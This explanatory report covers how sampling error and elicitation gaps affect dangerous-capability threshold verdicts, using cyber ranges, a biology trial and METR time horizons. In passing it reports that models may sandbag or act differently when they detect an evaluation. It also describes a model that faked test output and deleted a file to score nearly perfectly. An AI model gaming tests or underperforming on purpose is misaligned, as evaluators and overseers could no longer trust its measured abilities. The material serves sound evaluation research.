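# Elicitation gaps and sampling noise as sources of error in dangerous-capability threshold verdicts

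## How a test score becomes a threshold verdict

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run them before a release, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Many of these companies have also published safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the Forum, an industry body, has a policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The policies describe in words a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold verdict is the judgement that a model has crossed that threshold, has not crossed it, or may have crossed it.

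Verdicts rest largely on test scores, and some of the error in those scores is sampling error. Evaluators use a limited number of tasks and attempts, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The confidence interval reported with a score describes this error. A model can also score low because the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it refused or held back. Getting a model to perform at its best on a test is called elicitation. When evaluators elicit less than a real attacker could, the shortfall is an elicitation gap, and repeating the test does not close it. Which of the two errors affects verdicts more is an empirical question.

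### From threat to verdict

GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's model for programming work, is a good example because the company published each step. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a model as having "High" cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. The model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

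Nobody can directly measure whether a model meets that threshold, so OpenAI reviewed past incidents of severe harm and found that each had required the same skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid discovery. It paired each skill with a proxy task, which evaluators can run safely and on which success should go along with success at the real task. It tested exploitation with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, and whole operations with its own Cyber Range, an emulated network.

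Each test then needed a cutoff, the numerical score that stands in for the capability threshold. OpenAI calls its cutoffs "canary thresholds". Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test; GPT-5.2-Codex, the immediate predecessor, was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. Because OpenAI regards passing as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, it concluded only that it could not rule High capability out, and it applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. In August 2026 OpenAI reached the same kind of verdict one level up, when it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in a model named Astra.

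Models with similar scores can receive different verdicts. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so if both models faced the same set, the difference is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI also weighed other evidence, and the Cyber Range results may have mattered more.

Passing a cutoff does not determine the verdict either. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one cyber set but none of the 13 in a newer set from end to end. Google judged that the model had met an "alert threshold" but not reached the critical level, and still kept its mitigations in place.

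Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend basing the cutoff on the decision that the test will inform. They give the example of an official worried about software developers who attack the critical infrastructure that employs them. The relevant ability is moving between machines inside the network, and the official might set the threshold at code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. They want experts to agree on the figure while designing the test, so that no one argues over it after seeing the result. A second method is to base the cutoff on human performance. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, propose measuring how a technical non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice perform without the model, then testing whether the model raises the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

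### Success, failure and the burden on rule-out claims

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success on a test, such as breaking into a server, sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failure sets no upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of the model. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and a loop in which to act, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt.

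Evaluators make a rule-out claim when they conclude from a low test score that a model lacks a capability. This conclusion depends on assumptions that the score does not establish. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list them for existing models in *Declare and Justify*. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. Success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the real one, since otherwise a model could fail the test and still cause the harm another way. The elicitation must also have been adequate. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state and justify these assumptions, and that development stop where the justification is poor.

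Goemans and colleagues build similar premises into a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. In their template, the evaluation result supports the claim of inability only alongside a separate claim that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. That separate claim can be false because the evaluators did too little work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In 2024 they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception.

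Evaluators who reach an "above" verdict still have to defend the step from proxy to real harm, as OpenAI's caution over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates. But unlike evaluators who rule a capability out, they do not need to assume that nobody could have gotten better results from the model.

Researchers disagree about how heavy a burden this is. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle meet it for misuse by people, provided the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. For a model acting on its own, they see no way to meet it by observing behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is more hopeful about null results and gives a way to weigh them. The weight depends on how often the procedure would have elicited the harm from a dangerous model, compared with an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one campaign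 that fails to elicit the harm cuts the odds that the model is dangerous rather than acceptable by a factor of nine. If they are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5.

A model's failure on a test can be strong evidence that it lacks an ability if the test procedure is known to reveal that ability reliably in models that have it. Measuring this requires trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. Even a good record on reference models is a poor guide to a model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

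### The two errors in one equation

Comparing the two errors requires a fixed target. Let p* be the success rate that the relevant actor could reach on the test's tasks with the model within the period the verdict must cover.

The relevant actor depends on the threat. A novice may have only public tools and known tricks for getting round refusals, while a state may have a private database of vulnerabilities to fine-tune the model on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* therefore advises evaluators to match their effort to what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve. If the danger is the model acting on its own, p* isn't limited by any human's skill and is closer to the model's own limit. The period a verdict covers also matters, because outsiders keep finding better prompts and tools after a release. For the same model, p* can be higher for a verdict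 that must hold for a year than for one that must hold for a month. The Forum suggests leaving room for these improvements or treating results as valid for a limited time.

Now let e stand for the elicitation that the evaluators used, and p(e) for the model's true success rate under it, the figure they would approach if they could repeat the test without end. What they observe is

observed score = p(e) + noise

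where the noise is sampling error and averages out to zero. The elicitation gap is

g = p* − p(e)

and the observed score therefore misses the target by noise − g. Squaring that and averaging over repetitions of the test gives the standard result that mean squared error is variance plus squared bias:

mean squared error = variance of the noise + g²

Bias is systematic error, which pushes a score in the same direction each time. If the evaluators make n independent attempts with the same chance of success, the variance is p(e) × (1 − p(e)) / n. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the squared bias, g², unchanged because it doesn't depend on n.

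Suppose a hypothetical test has a cutoff of 50%, p(e) is 45% and p* is 60%. With 100 attempts, the variance is about 0.0025 and the squared gap is 0.0225. With 10,000 attempts, the variance is close to zero but the squared gap is unchanged, so the measured score will be very close to 45%, which is below the cutoff even though p* is above it. Now suppose p* is 47% and the evaluators can run only 50 attempts. The variance is then about 0.005 and the squared gap is 0.0004, so chance is a much larger problem than the gap, and running more attempts is the right remedy. The equation doesn't show which case is more common.

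The gap can also be negative. Evaluators often have access that attackers lack, such as the ability to fine-tune the model or use a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They may then get more out of the model than the relevant actor could, in which case the score overstates the threat from that actor. Barnett and Thiergart regard this advantage as one of the better grounds for a rule-out claim about misuse, but they add that it lasts only until someone steals or leaks the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model too.

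Both p(e) and p* also depend on how the evaluators count successes. For its capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI ran 16 attempts per challenge and reported a measure that counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. On CVE-Bench it measured success on a single attempt, because an attacker who needs many tries is easier to detect. The same model can score very differently under the two rules. Kaur makes the general point that a measured rate always depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way the evaluators sampled, as well as on the model.

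### When the proxy is not the harm

Even if evaluators knew p* exactly, they would know only how well the relevant actor could do on the proxy tasks, which may be easier or harder than causing the harm itself. The equation does not include this third source of error.

OpenAI's three tests err mostly by being too easy. Its capture-the-flag challenges follow prescripted attack paths. The Cyber Range has no defenders watching for intruders. It also has less clutter than a network that has been in use for years, which makes the best attack path easier to spot. If a test is public, a model may also have seen the answers in training. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote a command and its expected output, including the correct answer, without touching the test environment. They also describe a debugging task scored on whether the model's output matched a certain file. The model deleted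 the file, submitted nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

Other features make a test harder or narrower than real-world misuse. Developers often cut off internet access for safety, whereas real attackers have it. OpenAI withheld the web applications' source code in its CVE-Bench runs, although the applications are free and open-source and a real attacker could download the code. Testing one model at a time also misses what someone could do by combining several, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

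Kaur makes the general logical point that a clean result on test tasks puts no limit on behaviour in the world unless one assumes something about how the two are linked. Experts can defend such an assumption, but not by sampling more of the same tasks. Commercial pressure can also distort the assumption, because evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly, as Goemans and colleagues warn.

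Proxy error may add to the elicitation gap or offset it. For example, weak elicitation lowers a score and overly easy tasks raise it, so together they could produce the right verdict by luck. Evaluators usually guard against these errors with a safety margin, setting the cutoff below the level judged dangerous, and they have to decide how much of each error the margin should allow for.

### What a wrong verdict costs

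A wrong "below" verdict leads the developer to release a dangerous model without the safeguards its abilities call for. In the cyber example, attackers get a tool that can automate operations, and the developer learns of the mistake from victims or from its own monitoring. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot take the model back.

A wrong "above" verdict also does harm. Most cyber skills serve defenders as well as attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum says that firms must weigh the benefit to defenders when they set safeguards. Restrictions on a harmless model slow down the people who would have used it to find and repair flaws. Gekker and colleagues add that if evaluations raise alarms too readily, people may over time stop believing them, even once the danger is real.

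Kaur turns the balance into a rule. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Deployment is justified only if, after the test, the odds that the model is dangerous are at most 1 to L. A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs test results that shift the odds at least a hundredfold. With the earlier example of a procedure with rates of 90% and 10%, the regulator would need three independent failures to elicit the harm, since two shift the odds only 81-fold.

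A developer can also reduce the harm from a wrong "below" verdict by preparing safeguards before any score requires them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. By then, the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

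## Sampling error and the bounds it sets

AI developers were late to adopt long-established statistical methods for measuring sampling error. Miller (2024), writing at Anthropic, observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that most published scores lacked error bars, and he set out formulas for evaluators to use. Later guidance has mostly corrected or extended his approach for small tests, which tests of dangerous capabilities often are.

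### From one attempt to an interval

If a model solves a task with probability p, its success rate over n independent attempts has the variance p × (1 − p) / n, as in the previous section. The square root of the variance is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed rate to estimate the standard error. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. If observed rates follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which gives an interval from 21% to 39%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the interval's width takes four times as many attempts.

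Readers of published charts have to check which of these quantities the error bars show. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies usually plot one standard error on either side of the score, often without a label. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of covering the true value, and a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

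The bell curve is also a poor approximation when n is small. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives an interval from 2% to 58%. For 0 in 10, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though ten failures don't prove the model incapable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the method was less reliable with smaller sets.

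An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids the approximation. Its lower end is the success rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. Its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as low would have a 2.5% chance. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which here runs from 10.8% to 60.3%. The intervals calculated below are exact because the extra width errs on the side of caution for a rule-out claim.

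### Repeated attempts and new tasks

All of this assumes independent attempts. Ten attempts at one task are independent evidence about that task but not about tasks of that kind, because the task may be unusually easy or hard for the model.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The variance of a score then has two parts. One comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, the other from the model's inconsistency on a single task. With n tasks and K attempts at each,

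variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n

Raising K, the number of attempts per task, reduces only the variance that comes from inconsistent results on the same task. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the variance within them averages 1/6, so even unlimited attempts remove no more than two thirds of the total.

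Suppose evaluators run ten tasks of this kind 100 times each. If they treat the 1,000 attempts as independent, they get a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct standard error for performance on new tasks is 9.2 points, about what 29 independent attempts would give.

Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster. Questions about the same passage of text form a cluster, and Miller found that accounting for these clusters on one reading test raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. His correction adds up how far the scores within each cluster move together. But it needs a fair number of clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives unreliable intervals on small data sets.

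OpenAI's CVE-Bench runs, with 34 challenges and three attempts at each, show how sampling error affects a real threshold test. A score of 90% has a standard error of 3.0 points if all 102 attempts are independent and 5.1 points if the three attempts at a challenge always have the same result. The three-point difference between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex is therefore too small to distinguish from sampling error under either assumption, unless the two models' results can be compared challenge by challenge, since both faced the same set.

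Miller recommends comparing two models question by question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels some of the noise. If the two models' scores have equal variance, the share of the variance removed equals the correlation between them, so a correlation of one third cuts the variance by a third. Miller calculates that even with a cut of that size, an evaluation would need about 970 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time.

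The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since named the two kinds of claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a test's fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all questions of a similar kind. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A threshold verdict needs at least generalized accuracy, since an attacker will not be working on the evaluators' tasks.

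Keller and colleagues estimate it with a generalized linear mixed model, which treats each success as depending on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and assumes that the difficulties come from a common distribution. They applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks. The method often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. It also separates the two parts of the variance. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question. On logical fallacies, the reverse was true. An evaluator with money for more runs would gain more from new questions in the first case and from repeating existing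 ones in the second.

Guidance has not settled on the smallest sample size for which an interval should be reported. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package, evalstats, that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points. That default is sensible for comparing products, but in dangerous-capability testing, ten expensive runs may be all the evidence there is, and even a very wide interval is more informative than a score alone.

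### How many failures exclude a capability

A rule-out claim often rests on a test that the model failed every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. After 100 attempts with no successes, evaluators can exclude success rates above roughly 3%. They need 59 such attempts to exclude a rate of 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and 299 to exclude 1%. The limit is one-sided because only the high end matters to a rule-out claim. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/n.

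By the same arithmetic, an attacker who can retry freely with a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 59 attempts, so even a rate that low can matter.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns this reasoning into a general test. The evaluators choose a success rate p₀ that safety requires the model to stay below. They assume the model's rate is at least p₀ and conclude that the capability is absent only if the observed number of successes would be improbably low under that assumption. The burden of proof is on the rule-out claim, because a developer with too little data cannot claim safety, just as a researcher with too little data cannot claim an effect in an ordinary significance test.

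The test can tolerate some successes if the evaluators make more attempts. The figures below follow from the binomial distribution at 95% confidence.

| Rate to exclude | Attempts needed with no success | Attempts needed with one success | Attempts needed per capability with no success, when testing ten capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 528 |

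The last column accounts for developers testing for many dangers at once. If a model sits exactly at the limit on ten independent capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten tests may have at most a 0.5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and a second one, due to Simes, which ranks the results and applies a looser standard to the weaker ones.

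A test can also be too small to reliably clear a model whose true success rate is below the limit. In a rule-out test, power is the probability of clearing such a model. Suppose the limit is 5% and the model's true rate is 1%. The chance that 59 attempts produce no successes is then only 55%, so evaluators who stop at 59 will fail to clear the model almost half the time. To clear it at least 80% of the time, they could plan 124 attempts and allow up to two successes.

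Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential version can reduce the number of attempts by checking the evidence after each one. It divides the probability of the results so far at a low rate by their probability at p₀. With rates of 1% and 5%, each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Evaluators declare the capability absent once the ratio passes an upper boundary, and abandon that claim if it drops below a lower one. With a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at the limit and an 80% chance of clearing one at 1%, the upper boundary is 16. A model that never succeeds reaches it after 68 attempts, compared with 124 under the fixed plan, and each success along the way takes about 39 further failures to offset. Across the cases they studied, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving at up to 40% when the capability is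 absent.

They then applied the tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This finding depends partly on how one reads the policies, because most describe a capability threshold in words without giving a rate. Small test sets can cause this problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved none of 13 hard cyber challenges from end to end. Even if those challenges were a random sample of their kind, the result would be compatible with the model solving up to 21% of similar ones.

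### Ten runs through a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with four subnets and about 20 hosts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

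| Version of Mythos Preview | Runs completed | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April report | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| May report | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The success rate doubled, but the intervals overlap over most of their length. By Fisher's exact test, if both versions were equally able, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven with a probability of about 0.37, far above the conventional limit of 0.05. With a policy cutoff at 50% on this range, the first version would have fallen below the cutoff and the second above it, but neither result would have ruled out the opposite verdict.

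Ten runs of each version are too few to conclude that the two were equally capable. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a Fisher test on ten runs of each would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require between 40 and 50 runs of each, and each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Other evidence favours a real improvement. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes it as much stronger than the early version.

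The small number of runs also limits conclusions about the weaker models. In the April comparison, AISI ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each at the full token budget, and neither finished in any run. Ten failures exclude only completion rates above 26%. Mythos Preview's three completions are not significantly different from zero completions in ten runs (p = 0.21). Several older models had five full-length runs each, enough to exclude only rates above 45%.

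Counting steps uses more of the data than counting completions, but here it adds little. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The three completed runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, and most of its lead over Opus 4.6 comes from those three runs. AISI's chart shades the range between each model's best and worst runs. This range tends to widen as runs are added, so it shouldn't be read as a confidence interval, which narrows with more runs.

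All of these intervals concern one network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range as a single task, with its 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so the ten runs form one cluster. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how often the model defeats this network, but would add almost no information about how often it would defeat others. Performance varies between networks. The April version finished "The Last Ones" three times but never finished "Cooling Tower", where it got stuck in a section of ordinary office systems.

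Three completed attacks show that the model can carry out an attack of this kind on a small, undefended network, and sampling error does not weaken this lower bound. The model's success rate is much less certain.

### A laboratory trial with nine completions

Human trials have the same difficulty and are more expensive, because each data point is a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet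 alone.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, AI access could have done anything from cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

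Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. A survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At rates like these, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The work turned out to be far harder than expected. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to about 12% completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

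To get more out of the data, the researchers fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The estimate is for a single typical task, not for the whole workflow, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. However, other results also suggest a benefit, since the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and its members tended to get further through the procedures.

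The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The second result is below the usual 0.05 significance threshold, but it is one of many comparisons in the study, and a Bonferroni correction for even three of them would raise its p-value above 0.05.

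The trial indicates that the models of mid-2025, used as these novices used them, probably did not raise success on a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. That is some evidence that they fall below a danger threshold set at a threefold increase, but it does not rule out that they reach one set at a doubling.

### What the interval takes as given

The bounded claim carries the condition "used as these novices used them", and a similar condition applies to every interval above. Each confidence interval is for p(e), the success rate under the elicitation that the evaluators used. It is also an interval for p*, the rate that the relevant actor could reach, only if p(e) and p* are equal.

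AISI thinks Mythos Preview would have done better on the ranges if it had been given more than 100 million tokens per run, so the interval from 7% to 65% applies to the model working within that budget. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI uses a much lower budget and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time. It says both choices lead it to understate what the models can do.

In the biology trial, the participants did the elicitation themselves, after four hours of training in using AI models. Two in five of those with AI access never uploaded an image, although a model can find a photograph of a cell culture easier to assess than a novice's description. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between heavier use and success at cell culture, which is weak evidence against a large elicitation gap from too little use. They estimate that heavier use multiplied the odds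 of success by 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so sampling error also obscures how much the elicitation mattered. They warn against reading their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Evaluators can include some of the uncertainty from elicitation in the interval by varying how they elicit the capability. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes treating configurations, such as different wordings of a prompt, as a sample from a larger pool, just as other analyses treat questions. A hierarchical model can then estimate the spread across configurations from a few trials of each, and the resulting interval accounts for that variation. However, the interval still describes typical performance across configurations like the ones tried, whereas an attacker will look for the best configuration and may find one that was not in the evaluators' pool.

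## What the interval around a METR time horizon includes and omits

Evaluators rarely list the errors that their intervals leave out, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, has published such a list for its best-known measurement, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measurement. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model usually finishes much faster. METR has used time horizons as evidence on whether a model could automate AI research, a danger for which OpenAI and Anthropic both have capability thresholds.

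### From passes and failures to hours

METR's suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimated the time. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that each model typically makes eight attempts at a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new results, gives the number as six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

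METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task and p(t) is the model's predicted success rate on it. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. When t equals h, the predicted rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

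The same two numbers give the horizon at any other success rate. At 80% it is

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry's figures put its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. A curve with that slope gives a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the curve crosses 50% near the end of the data. It also crosses at a shallow angle, so a slight change in its shape can move the horizon by hours.

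### What the bootstrap covers

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test by resampling the existing one. Each round draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks from each chosen family, then attempts from each chosen task. The draws are with replacement, so some families appear more than once and, in an average round, about 37% do not appear. METR refits the curve to each resampled data set to get a new horizon. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these horizons.

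Resampling whole families avoids treating related tasks as independent, and it captures the largest part of the sampling error, which comes from the choice of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was 50%, differences between tasks contribute 0.167 to the variance of a single result, and inconsistency on the same task contributes 0.083. Averaging eight attempts per task reduces the 0.083 to about 0.01. About 94% of the remaining variance then comes from the choice of tasks, so further attempts would barely reduce it.

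The resulting intervals are wide. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a later METR note that the error was usually about a factor of two in each direction and was growing as models neared the top of the suite. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author could not say whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' results are correlated.

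Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The revision was also a rough test of the old intervals. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, but stayed inside its old interval of 68 to 281 minutes. METR listed old and new estimates for seven models, and six of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals. The exception was a version of GPT-4 whose horizon fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just below its old lower limit of 4.0. The test was easy to pass, though, because the intervals are meant to cover an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, some of them with changes. METR also thinks the new tasks probably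 come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap only resamples the tasks in the suite, so it cannot allow for kinds of task that the suite lacks.

### Errors outside the interval

Until March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry then looked for other choices that could change the horizons as much.

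| Source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% horizon | Covered by the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives | No |
| Noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | No |
| Inclusion of public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them; usually within 5–10% for other models | Only as chance variation between tasks |

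The logistic curve introduces error because it predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, which models occasionally fail. These failures weigh heavily in the fit, since one failure at a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as one at a task with a predicted rate of 50%. A flatter curve fits such failures better, but it lowers the 80% horizon and, with no very long tasks to constrain the other end, raises the 50% horizon.

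Barry demonstrated the effect by editing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Barry also tried eleven other curves and smoothing methods, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

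Noise in the human times is harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so most of the longest tasks are labeled with estimates. A task is more likely to rank among the longest if random error made its estimate too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, and a model that completes them gets too much credit.

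To gauge this effect, Barry added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contain raises the horizon by about 57% on average. Removing the existing noise would therefore lower it by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. This correction is very rough, because individual simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Barry also capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%. This suggests that the high figures are not due to gross overestimates of a few long tasks.

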